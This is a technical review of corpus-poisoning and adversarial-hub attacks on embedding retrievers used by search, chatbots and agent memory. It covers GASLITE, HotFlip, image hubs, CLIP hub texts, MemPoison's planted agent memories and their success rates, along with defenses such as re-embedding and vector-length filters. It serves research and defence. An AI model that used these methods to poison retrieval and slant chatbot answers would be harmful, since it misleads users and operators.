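The attacker does control the vector if the operator downloads a dataset that already contains embeddings. Sites such as Hugging Face host many of these datasets, including financial and medical ones, and people share them because embedding a large collection is expensive. An attacker could upload an altered copy with extra entries. Someone who broke into a database could also write vectors to it, though they could do plenty of other damage too. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, which announces a tool for detecting hubs, warns companies not to assume that their vector databases are trustworthy.

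Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the centres from part of the database or from a similar dataset. Their main experiments compute the centres from all the stored vectors, so they don't measure how well the attack would work with estimated centres.

Re-embedding the text defeats the attack, because each phishing message then gets the vector its own words produce. A spot check would probably also expose the attack, since at a 1% budget, a random sample of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one whose vector doesn't match its text.

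### Adversarial hubs made from images

Many image search systems let anyone upload a picture, which gives an attacker nearly as much freedom as inserting a vector directly. These systems use multimodal models, which map images and text (and sometimes audio) into one space so that a written query can find a photograph. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary images into hubs in such a space.

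The method starts with the centroid of 100 caption embeddings, which stand in for the queries users might type. The attacker takes any image, such as an advertisement, and changes its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to raise its cosine similarity to that centroid. Each colour value can change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people still see the original picture.

The main test used MS COCO, with 5,000 photographs as the collection and 25,000 captions as queries. With the model ImageBind, one adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 captions, or 84.5%. The strongest natural hub, an unaltered photograph, ranked first for 102. Each photograph has only five captions of its own, so even the natural hub ranked first for many captions written for other photographs. One image in 5,000 is a budget of 0.02%, a fiftieth of the main Black-Hole budget.

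The centroid formula fits these results quite well. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.219 between captions, so the highest average cosine a single vector can have with them should be about √0.219, or 0.47. The centre of all the captions had an average cosine of 0.454 with them, and an altered image reached 0.392. A genuine photograph averaged 0.311 with its own captions, so the altered image typically outscored the correct photograph.

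Genuine matches score so low because the model keeps images and text in largely separate regions. The average cosine between a random image and all the captions was 0.014. The hub moves towards the text, while genuine photographs stay among the images. The Black-Hole Attack aims at the centre of the stored vectors rather than the centre of the queries, so this separation may also explain why it reached only 35% of queries on ScienceQA, a benchmark that combines images and text.

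Text retrieval compares text with text, so image-to-image search is the closer parallel. The attack took first place much less often there. With OpenCLIP-ViT and 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 4.1% of queries and in the top ten for 90.7%, though ten results are 5% of such a small collection. The 84.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what one document could do in a text retriever.

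Using more than 100 captions brought little improvement, as the formula predicts. At an average cosine of about 0.21, a centroid of 100 queries already achieves 98% of the ceiling on new queries. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the centroid with the medoid, the most central of the 100 captions, the hub's share of first places fell from 85.1% (the average over 100 hubs) to 11.8%. The better target was therefore a point that no caption in the sample occupies, much like the empty centres of the Black-Hole Attack.

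These were white-box attacks. Hubs tuned on three other models ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind, but one of those models, OpenCLIP-ViT, uses the same core image encoder as ImageBind. On two models with less similar designs, transferred hubs ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions.

### Hubs aimed at one concept

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for particular subjects. Some hubs targeted all the captions that contained a chosen word, while others each targeted one of 1,000 clusters of captions with similar meanings, such as captions about outdoor adventures.

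| Hub's target | First for targeted captions (%) | Top ten for targeted captions (%) | First for other captions (%) | Top ten for other captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word | 28.6 | 61.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| One cluster | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

The cluster results fit the theory's prediction for similar queries, but the word results are puzzling. A hub aimed at all captions ranks first for 85% of them. A hub aimed only at captions containing a particular word should match or beat it on those captions, at least in average similarity, but it did far worse.

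The researchers built each of these hubs from the captions it targeted, so the 100% doesn't measure how well a cluster hub works on new queries. In a separate experiment that does, they built cluster hubs from video captions in another dataset, MSR-VTT, and tested them on MS COCO captions from the same clusters. These hubs ranked first for 91% of the captions, while general hubs built from MSR-VTT ranked first for only 36%. An attacker with imperfect knowledge of users' queries therefore loses much less effectiveness by targeting a narrow subject. A method for reducing natural hubness stopped the general hubs from ranking first, but concept hubs remained largely effective against it.

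### From a vector back to words

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, tried the reverse task of finding a text that scores well with almost any image. CLIP is a widely used model that embeds images and captions in one space. Some researchers use it to grade captions with CLIPScore, which is normally 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the caption and image embeddings.

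The search first computes the best possible vector, which is the centroid of the image vectors in a tuning set. A second model, trained to reconstruct captions from their vectors, then turns the centroid into 4,096 candidate texts, and the researchers keep the best one. Finally, the search tries every token in the vocabulary at one position after another and keeps the replacements that raise the average score most. For one version of CLIP, this took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors. The method needs only the embedding model's outputs, not its weights.

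The result was a string of 23 tokens that begins "today color photo" and continues as gibberish. On the MS COCO test images it scored 0.842 on average, while the human captions written for those images scored 0.759. It scored higher than the human caption on 78.6% of the images. Deguchi and colleagues repeated the search on ten CLIP-type models, and on MS COCO the hub text had a higher average than the human captions for all ten. On nocaps, a dataset they had not used for tuning, it had a higher average for five of the ten.

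The hub text had a smaller effect on search. When the researchers added it to the captions and searched them with images, the share of correct first results fell from 50.5% to 44.2%. Adding a random caption instead made no difference. If the hub text displaced right and wrong results equally often, it ranked first for about 12% of images. Ranking first is much harder than beating one human caption because the text has to beat every caption in the collection. The most accurate of the five models tested had the largest drop, from 70.4% to 41.1%.

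A plot of the search shows that the text started among the captions, then left them and moved towards the middle of the images as the search replaced its tokens. Text can therefore reach parts of the space that ordinary captions don't occupy. But this text was meaningless, and a filter for unnatural language could probably catch it.

### How close text can get

For text retrievers, Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much less successful an attack is when it must use text instead of freely placed vectors. They simulated a perfect attack by placing vectors exactly at the centroids of groups of queries, and compared it with GASLITE, a white-box attack that has to find text for the same targets. For queries about a single concept and a budget of ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every model.

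Attacks that target all queries are harder. With 100 passages, GASLITE reached the top ten for 5 to 20% of MS MARCO queries on most models. The simulated vectors indicate that success would keep rising with more passages, but the attacker would still have to find text for each vector.

The Black-Hole attacks on broad query sets use only vectors, so the results can't establish how well text would do. They are better evidence of which attacks would fail. If a vector at a centre can't outrank the genuine documents, a text whose vector is only near that centre probably can't either, at least under cosine scoring. This isn't a strict limit, because the centroid isn't always the best target, and Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that an imperfect search may find a text that does better than the centroid.

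## Nine retrievers under the same attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif were the first to link the geometry of a text retriever's embedding space to its vulnerability to corpus poisoning. They ran the GASLITE attack against nine models, using the same collection, target queries and number of passages for each. With one passage per subject, the attack captured between 5% and almost 100% of queries, depending on the model. High success rates were associated with dot-product scoring, an anisotropic embedding space and target queries that resemble one another.

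### Models and subjects

Five of the models score passages by cosine similarity (E5, Arctic, GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet) and four by dot product (Contriever, Contriever-ms, ANCE and mMPNet). All are small. MiniLM has 23 million parameters and the others have 109 to 125 million. Models of that size are popular because the operator has to run the model on every document. The collection was all of MS MARCO.

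For the main test, Ben-Tov and Sharif counted the nouns in MS MARCO's queries, excluded the rarest and the most common, and picked eight subjects from the rest: Harry Potter, iPhones, vaccines, sandwiches, flowers, mortgages, Boston and golf. Each had between 116 and 494 queries. GPT-4 wrote a hostile sentence about each subject, such as one calling sandwiches boring and unimaginative, and every adversarial passage on the subject opened with that sentence. They gave the attacker half of the queries and tested the attack on the other half.

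People often search for the same things, so a random split can put near-copies of the attacker's queries in the test set. The researchers compared each test query with the most similar query the attacker had, and few pairs were as close as paraphrases. On the 30% of test queries least like anything the attacker had seen, success fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for iPhones, so similar queries helped the attack but it did not depend on them.

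The attacker may not need real queries. In another test, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 250 queries per subject, and passages tuned on these sometimes did as well as passages tuned on real queries.

### One target vector

As described earlier, GASLITE maximises a passage's average similarity to the sample queries. If $E$ is the embedding model and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the sample queries, the attacker looks for the text $p$ with the largest value of

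$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E(q_i)\Big) \cdot E(p).$$

The part in brackets is the queries' centroid. It doesn't depend on $p$, so the attacker computes it only once. Each candidate text then needs one comparison, whether there are 50 sample queries or 25,000. Zhong and colleagues had maximised the same average by scoring candidates against the queries one at a time.

A model might resist an attack because its queries are too spread out for a few vectors to reach, or because the optimiser can't find text whose embedding is near the centroid of a group of queries. The "perfect" attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif separates these two reasons by planting the centroids themselves instead of text, which removes only the second obstacle.

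For dot-product models, the researchers also had to choose a length for the planted vectors. They used the 99th percentile, so only 1% of genuine passages had longer vectors. Actual adversarial passages can have longer vectors than that, so GASLITE can do better than the "perfect" attack on these models.

### Results from one query to all queries

When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE's passage ranked first for all 50 test queries on all nine models. The models differed only when the same passages had to rank highly for many queries. The table gives the percentage of held-out queries with an adversarial passage in the top ten.

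| Model | Scoring | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages | All queries, 100 "perfect" vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
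| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Ten planted passages about one subject reached the top ten for more than half of the held-out queries on six of the nine models. On all nine, they reached the top 100 for nearly every query, in a corpus of 8.8 million genuine passages.

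To target all queries, the attacker used a sample of 25,000 queries, and the test used about 7,000 others. A single passage had no effect on most models. Even with 100 passages, the success rate stayed below 20% on every model except the two Contrievers.

On Arctic, GASLITE reached 19% of all queries, while perfect vectors reached 81%. On E5 the figures were 10% and 47%. A better method of finding text could therefore reach many more queries on both models than GASLITE did. On MiniLM and aMPNet, even perfect vectors reached only about 1%, so a better search would barely help the attacker without more passages.

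The results for single subjects have held up outside the original experiments. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for optimising text, reused the Harry Potter queries against E5 and text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI offers only through an online interface. With ten passages, the attack succeeded on 72 to 76% of queries for both models. The attack on OpenAI's model used a random search that needs no access to the weights. Passages tuned on one model usually fail on another, but that protects a model with secret weights only if the attacker can't query it directly.

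### A chatbot and a fictional phone

For the chatbot test mentioned earlier, Ben-Tov and Sharif used OpenWebUI, an ordinary chat program that can search documents the user supplies. They gave it the seven Harry Potter books and kept its default retriever, MiniLM, which was one of the hardest of the nine to attack. For each question, the program passed the top three passages to the language model GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answer.

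The researchers inserted ten adversarial passages at random places in the first book. They had tuned these passages on MS MARCO queries for the main experiment and reused them unchanged. The program then split the books into its own chunks, so an adversarial passage often ended up in the same chunk as a piece of the story.

GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books portray Harry, such as whether he is egotistic. An adversarial passage was among the top three results for 13 questions (65%), and 7 of the answers (35%) were negative about Harry. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. When they inserted the hostile sentence without tuned text, the program retrieved it for one question and no answer turned negative.

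With only twenty questions, the 35% estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 59%. The questions also suited the attack. The hostile sentence calls Harry self-absorbed, which is nearly a direct answer to whether he is egotistic. A question about the plot would have been harder to attack this way.

A second test gave the adversarial passages much more competition. The researchers invented a phone brand and wrote a short advertisement for it. They added 200 passages promoting real phones to the full MS MARCO collection and searched it with E5, using questions a shopper might ask. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten, but ten copies with tuned text did so for 76% of held-out questions. That is about as often as the iPhone, which roughly 115,000 passages in the collection mention.

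### Dot-product models and long vectors

With one passage per subject, GASLITE's success rate averaged 63% on the four dot-product models and 26% on the five cosine models. On dot-product models, the attack can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer.

On Contriever, the hostile message alone had an average score of 0.46 with the target query, and GASLITE's optimised passage scored 3.45. Some of that rise comes from the passage's embedding pointing closer to the query's, because the message alone was unrelated to the query. The message followed by the query itself is a fairer baseline. It scored 1.41, and GASLITE's passage scored nearly 2.5 times as high.

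One test query, which asks for the name of film cowboy Hopalong Cassidy's horse, shows the effect of length more directly. On Contriever-ms, the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and GASLITE's scored 4.29. The query scored 2.36 with itself, so its vector has a length of √2.36, or about 1.54. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the vector for GASLITE's passage must have a length of at least 4.29/1.54, or about 2.8. The longest genuine passage vectors on this model have a length of about 2. On E5, where length doesn't affect the score, GASLITE's passage also came first for this query, but by a smaller margin, 0.98 to 0.91.

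Unusually long vectors also make such passages easy to detect, as Zhong and colleagues had pointed out. A filter that removes every passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one caught GASLITE's passages on Contriever-ms. An attacker can partly evade this filter by keeping the vectors shorter, but the attack then loses most of its success. That loss is the best evidence that vector length itself affects the attack's success, because the model, the queries and the collection stay the same. The filter does little to protect a cosine retriever, where an attack doesn't need a long vector.

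The evidence about dot-product models in general is weaker. Contriever and Contriever-ms, two training stages of one model, account for nearly all of the difference between dot-product and cosine models. Without them, the average for dot-product models falls from 63% to 27%, almost the same as the 26% for cosine models.

aMPNet and mMPNet allow a closer comparison. Both start from the same language model, MPNet, and have the same number of parameters, but aMPNet uses cosine similarity and mMPNet uses the dot product. One passage reached 5% of a subject's queries on aMPNet and 25% on mMPNet. This fits the idea that dot-product scoring helps the attacker, but abnormal length can't be the whole reason. Perfect vectors never exceed the ordinary range of lengths, and they too did far better on mMPNet, with 18.5% of all queries compared with 1.1%. The two models also differ in their training and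 in how they combine the vectors of single tokens into one vector for the text.

ANCE counts as a dot-product model in the comparison, but its final layer normalisation gives all vectors similar lengths, so it should behave much like a cosine model. An unrelated message scored 698 on average with the target queries, and GASLITE's best passages scored 719. If the lengths are nearly equal, even unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.97. ANCE may therefore be vulnerable because its embeddings lie in an extremely narrow cone.

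### E5, MiniLM and the narrow cone

Ben-Tov and Sharif single out E5 and MiniLM among the cosine models. Random pairs of texts have high similarity on E5 and low similarity on MiniLM, and GASLITE did better on E5 in every test that targeted more than one known query. With ten passages per subject, it reached 70% of queries on E5 and 38% on MiniLM. The standard deviations across the eight subjects were 9 points on E5 and 15 on MiniLM, so the choice of subjects is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap.

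The text optimiser doesn't explain the gap either. With perfect vectors, which involve no text, the success rate for all queries was 47.1% on E5 and 1.3% on MiniLM. Something about where the two models place queries and passages must make E5 easier to attack.

The size of the gap in different tests also fits the theory. In the idealised example, a cone gave the attacker a large advantage against all queries but only a small one against a single concept. GASLITE reached 1.9 times as many queries on E5 as on MiniLM when ten passages targeted one subject, and 10 times as many when 100 passages targeted all queries.

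However, E5 also has nearly five times as many parameters as MiniLM, and its vectors have 768 dimensions compared with MiniLM's 384. aMPNet is a better match for E5 because it has the same size, number of layers and vector length. Its embeddings are at least as evenly spread as MiniLM's, and it is even harder to attack, so model size is an unlikely explanation.

The pattern is less clear with more models. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three newer cosine retrievers, GTE-ModernBERT and the LLM-based Qwen3-Embedding and Stella. The next table ranks all eight cosine models by the average similarity between an unoptimised message and unrelated queries, a rough proxy for the width of the cone.

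| Model | Cosine of unrelated message and query | One subject, 10 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 70.4 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45.0 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 53.5 |
| Stella | 0.20 | 20.3 |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.13 | 43.0 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 37.9 |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 26.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.52. With only eight models, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in ten. Stella and Arctic fit the trend worst. Stella was harder to attack than aMPNet despite its higher average cosine, but its low attack success rate may partly reflect a weaker attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't adapt GASLITE to larger models, and they expect that doing so would raise its success.

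Arctic was the easiest cosine model to attack, even though its average cosine between messages and queries was only 0.17. That average doesn't measure how close queries are to one another, and the attacker benefits when they are close. *MemPoison* (2026), which describes an attack on the stored memories of AI agents, measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts. It classed Arctic, E5 and ANCE as anisotropic, and MiniLM and aMPNet as more uniform. It also found that the more anisotropic models tended to be more vulnerable to its attack.

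Arctic may keep queries and passages in separate, narrow regions. Passages containing only the hostile message and a string of sample queries support this idea. A hundred of them reached the top ten for 8% of all queries on Arctic, compared with at most 0.4% on any other model. Text that reads like a query probably lands among Arctic's queries, where few genuine passages compete with it. If so, the average similarity of a model's documents, or of its documents and queries, could badly underestimate the risk. Evaluations should also measure the spread of the queries.

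### Alike and unlike queries

The third factor is a property of the target queries rather than the model. The more they differ in meaning, the harder they are to capture with a given number of passages. One GASLITE passage could rank first for any single known query. For queries about one subject, one passage reached 5 to 51% of them on every model except the Contrievers. For the full range of queries, one passage reached almost none on most models.

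This is the best supported of the three factors, because the comparison holds each model fixed. Architecture and training can't explain why the same model is easy to attack on one set of queries and hard on another. Part of the drop from one known query to a whole subject has another cause, since the attacker had never seen the test queries for the subject. That doesn't affect the drop from one subject to all queries, because both tests use unseen queries.

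The success rate also varied between subjects. On Qwen3-Embedding, ten passages reached 74% of the Harry Potter queries but only 26% of the iPhone queries. Questions about one series of books may have more in common than questions about a phone's price, repairs and software.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages tuned on more diverse queries worked better on other sets of queries. But someone who wants to promote a product or smear a public figure usually cares about one subject, and a handful of passages was enough for single-subject attacks on most models.

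### What nine models can establish

Some of the nine models are closely related. Two are Contrievers, Arctic's developers trained it on top of E5, and aMPNet and MiniLM belong to one series from the Sentence-Transformers library. In the main comparison, E5 and Arctic were the easiest cosine models to attack, and aMPNet and MiniLM were the hardest. Any property that E5 and Arctic share and the other pair lacks would therefore correlate with vulnerability just as well as anisotropy does. Adversarial passages sometimes transferred between related models such as E5 and Arctic, which also suggests that these models share more than a similar average cosine.

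The retrievers also differ in their training data. Contriever is the only one never trained on MS MARCO, and it performs poorly in ordinary searches there, with an nDCG@10 of 21 compared with 37 to 42 for the others. Its genuine results may be easier to outrank because it scores them badly. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are generally weaker on queries unlike their training data. The lack of MS MARCO training can't explain all of Contriever's vulnerability, because Contriever-ms was trained on MS MARCO and one passage still reached 99% of a subject's queries.

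The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of model. With 100 passages aimed at all queries, the attack's success rate against E5 was 9.5% on MS MARCO and 45.4% on NQ. The rate was also higher on NQ for the other three models tested on both datasets, although MiniLM's was only 3.7%, far below E5's. The researchers attribute the difference to MS MARCO's more difficult mix of queries. NQ's collection is also less than a third the size of MS MARCO's, so an adversarial passage competes with fewer others.

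*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attributes differences in its attack's success mainly to competition from genuine documents. It measures the competition for a query as the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, this score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. Queries on which the attack failed often had stronger competition. Larger, newer or proprietary models were no safer, and the paper concludes that the weakness is universal across models.

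That conclusion fits GASLITE's results for single known queries, where all nine models failed, but not the large differences between models when one passage has to rank well for many queries. Competition also depends partly on geometry, because the model determines how close genuine documents are to a query. The same score can also mean different things on different models. A cosine of 0.64 would be very high for unrelated texts on MiniLM but below average on E5.

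How the models rank by vulnerability also depends on the attack. With one passage per subject, the method of Zhong and colleagues reached 2% of queries on Contriever and 17% on E5, while GASLITE reached 99.9% on Contriever and 43% on E5, so Contriever looks safer than E5 only under the older method. That method had the token-conversion problem described earlier, and in this test it also had to work around a fixed message. E5 was easier to attack than MiniLM with both methods, so that difference doesn't depend on using GASLITE.

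On their poster, Ben-Tov and Sharif state without qualification that anisotropic spaces are more susceptible, but in the paper they describe all three factors only as correlates of attack success and leave their causal role to future research. Li and colleagues later examined the link between anisotropy and susceptibility in models with billions of parameters. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest that developers could deter attacks by encouraging isotropy during training. That would work only if anisotropy itself makes attacks easier, and comparing finished models can't show whether it does, because they differ in too many other ways.

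## Later comparisons: how well geometry predicts vulnerability

According to the cone hypothesis, a retriever is easier to poison when its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Most of the models the hypothesis was based on have 125 million parameters or fewer, but many leading retrievers are now built on large language models (LLMs) with billions. In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis on LLM-based retrievers. Average cosine similarity strongly predicted attack success on one of their three datasets, but three models account for most of that result.

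### Eight retrievers under the same HotFlip attack

Six of the eight retrievers are LLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3, Linq, GTE, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed. The last three have extra training for questions that require reasoning to match with a document. Contriever-ms and BGE-M3 are smaller BERT-type models. Only Contriever-ms uses dot-product scoring.

The white-box attack used the improved HotFlip described earlier and targeted all of a dataset's queries at once. As in the original attack by Zhong and colleagues, each 50-token passage targeted one of 10 or 50 groups of similar training queries. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries with an adversarial passage in the top 20, averaged over five random seeds.

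| Model | NQ, 10 passages | NQ, 50 | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 | HotpotQA, 10 | HotpotQA, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 78.8 | 94.8 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
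| ReasonIR | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the LLM-based retrievers resisted attack far better than Contriever-ms, but on MS MARCO, DIVER and ReasonEmbed were easier to attack than the much smaller BGE-M3. Results also varied greatly by dataset. With 50 passages, the attack on Linq reached 0.7% of MS MARCO queries and 43.8% of HotpotQA queries.

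ReasonEmbed and Qwen3 both start from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, produce vectors of 4,096 numbers and use cosine similarity. Yet on MS MARCO the attack reached 10.1% of queries on ReasonEmbed and 0.3% on Qwen3. The difference almost certainly comes from how their developers trained them for search.

### One strong correlation

For each dataset, Li and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its average cosine between random pairs of documents. They included seven models, leaving out Contriever-ms because its vulnerability depends on vector length. The correlation was 0.91 (p < 0.01) on MS MARCO, but they report no significant correlation on NQ or HotpotQA.

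With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the MS MARCO correlation is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.99. A correlation also has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link on the other two datasets. The study includes 36 such correlations (two measures of isotropy, six tests of robustness and three datasets), and the MS MARCO result would no longer be significant under a strict correction for that many tests. That correction is perhaps too harsh, since Ben-Tov and Sharif had already proposed this link.

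A bigger problem is that the MS MARCO success rates fall into two groups. With 50 passages, the attack reached 6 to 10% of queries on BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and less than 1% on the other four models. The difference between the groups accounts for 93% of the variance in success. The correlation therefore shows little more than that the three vulnerable models have more concentrated embeddings than the other four. If concentration were unrelated to poisoning, the three most vulnerable of seven models would still be the three most concentrated about one time in 35.

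HotpotQA is the better test because success rates there range from 0 to 55%. The models also rank quite differently than on MS MARCO, and the correlation between success on the two datasets is only 0.33 across the seven models. If each model has about the same average cosine on both datasets, average cosine can't have a correlation above roughly 0.69 with success on HotpotQA. A single number per model also can't explain why Linq resists the attack on only one of the two datasets.

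Search quality could also explain attack success on MS MARCO. When a retriever gives relevant documents high scores, planted ones are less likely to outrank them, and nDCG@10 has a correlation of −0.67 with attack success. ReasonIR is the exception, because its search quality is about as poor as that of DIVER and ReasonEmbed, but the attack almost never succeeded against it. On HotpotQA, the correlation is close to zero (0.07), so search quality doesn't explain attack success there either.

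Average cosine is better at predicting how much search quality falls when a query changes slightly. On MS MARCO, its correlation with the loss in quality is 0.91 when a word is misspelled and 0.97 when a word is replaced with a synonym. On NQ, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.85. These results don't independently confirm the one on poisoning, because the same models probably drive both. Misspellings on MS MARCO reduce nDCG@10 by about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed and about 17% for BGE-M3, compared with 6 to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. But the link with query wording is better supported than the link with poisoning, because it recurs across datasets.

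Li and colleagues measured the cone on documents because the document collections are much larger than the query sets and give steadier estimates. But attackers target queries, and LLM-based retrievers usually put a description of the search task before each one. That shared text could shift all the query embeddings in one direction without affecting the documents' average cosine. If so, the measure would understate the risk, as it may for Arctic.

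### Other measures and model size

IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread, was a poor predictor of poisoning success. The correlations were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, none of them significant. All three are positive, so models with more even variance were, if anything, easier to poison. These results count against the broad claim that isotropy of any kind protects a retriever. They don't contradict the cone hypothesis, because IsoScore doesn't depend on the location of the mean, which gives a cone its direction.

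The researchers also tried the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. A network with small spectral norms should respond smoothly to small changes in its input, which might make it harder to manipulate. Averaged over each model's layers, the spectral norm correlated with poisoning success at 0.39 on MS MARCO, 0.01 on NQ and −0.04 on HotpotQA, but none of these correlations was significant. Li and colleagues point out that the theory concerns small continuous changes, whereas someone attacking a text retriever replaces whole tokens.

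Within the Qwen3 family, which has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, larger models seemed to resist the attack better. With 50 passages, the attack's success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% on the smallest version to 11.0% on the largest. It also fell with size on MS MARCO, but on NQ it was slightly lower for the middle version than for the largest.

Model size predicts vulnerability poorly across model families. ReasonEmbed has 8 billion parameters, yet the attack reached 24.1% of HotpotQA queries on it, almost the same share as on the smallest Qwen3 model. The size comparison also does not test the cone hypothesis, because it relates the attack's success to the number of parameters and not to the spread of the embeddings.

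### A weak attack can make a model look robust

GTE's zeros are the most striking result in the table, but they come from a single attack method. *TROPT*, the later framework by Ben-Tov and Sharif, provides the best evidence on how much the method matters. They ran 14 text optimisers against MiniLM, E5 and the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3's embedding model. Every optimiser had the same eight subjects and hostile statements, and the same compute limit for a given model. The researchers ranked the optimisers by how close their passages came to the centroid of the target queries.

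The three best methods by closeness had average ranks of 2.3, 2.5 and 3.1 out of 14, and a gap of about two ranks is statistically significant. Methods that ranked lower on closeness also tended to reach fewer unseen queries. The rank correlation between closeness and success on unseen queries was 0.95.

HotFlip is probably one of the weaker methods. In a parallel test of the same 14 optimisers on chatbots, which tried to make the model comply with harmful requests, the basic version of HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. The two tests' rankings have a rank correlation of 0.94, so HotFlip can't have placed higher than tenth against the retrievers.

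Li and colleagues used an improved version of the original attack that may be considerably better. It did far better on Contriever-ms, but that model is an easy target. GASLITE, a stronger attack, used ten passages to reach 43% of the queries about a single subject on a Qwen3 embedding model. In the table, ten passages reached at most 1.3% of queries on Qwen3. The two tasks are too different to measure the gap between the attacks, but Qwen3's low figures in the table don't mean that it is safe from attacks on a narrower set of queries.

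Larger models also take more computing to attack, which complicates the finding about size. *TROPT* set a computing limit for the largest Qwen3 model that was 15 times the limit for the smallest and 600 times the limit for MiniLM, to allow roughly the same number of optimisation steps on each. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing can therefore run far fewer steps against a large model, which would make it look more robust even if its geometry were no better.

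Running Ben-Tov and Sharif's "perfect" attack, which plants centroids instead of text, would help explain GTE's zeros. If the centroids also failed, the cause would be GTE's geometry. If they succeeded, GTE would be protected by the difficulty of finding suitable text, which a better optimiser might overcome. The cause is equally uncertain for the other models near zero on MS MARCO, so it is also unclear how far the correlation of 0.91 reflects geometry.

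### Planted memories

*MemPoison* describes an attack on the long-term memory of an AI agent, which stores notes from past conversations and retrieves them by embedding similarity. The attacker gets the agent to store a false note containing a trigger phrase, so that the agent will retrieve the note when a later request includes the same phrase.

The researchers tuned triggers on one embedding model and tested them on others, using eight models in total. The link between anisotropy and vulnerability mentioned earlier comes from this test. For example, triggers transferred better to E5 than to aMPNet. The link agrees with the cone hypothesis, but seven of the eight models were also among Ben-Tov and Sharif's nine, so any peculiarity of those seven would affect both comparisons.

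The attack also differs from corpus poisoning, where an adversarial passage that targets all queries has to be close to texts that have little in common. In *MemPoison*, the note and the request share a phrase, and the optimisation moves texts containing that phrase away from ordinary ones. When the researchers removed this part of the objective, the share of triggered requests for which the note ranked first fell from 98% to 78% for a personal assistant, and from 95% to 33% for an agent that answered financial questions. The attack succeeded by moving these texts out of the crowded part of the space, where a hub would be. This result casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that hubness explains why concentrated models are more vulnerable.

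The shared phrase probably also explains why the triggers transfer. Any reasonable embedding model will place two texts closer together if they contain the same unusual words. The passages that Li and colleagues tuned had no such phrase, and their success rate on other models stayed below 1%, even for Contriever-ms, the easiest target, and for Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed, which share a language model. So a cone doesn't turn every strange text into a hub, and the attacker still has to find the right text for the particular model.

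### Strings without meaning

In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) tested whether a retriever can score gibberish above a real answer. He tuned a separate 256-character string for each query, using only the retriever's similarity scores and none of the query's words. The strings are mostly punctuation, digits and scattered letters. In 32 of the 35 combinations of five retrievers and seven datasets, the strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passages. In 28 of the 35, the median string ranked first in the whole collection.

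The three exceptions were all on ArguAna, whose queries are whole arguments. The strings were also less effective against ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. There they outranked the best relevant passage for 2% to 61% of queries, depending on the dataset.

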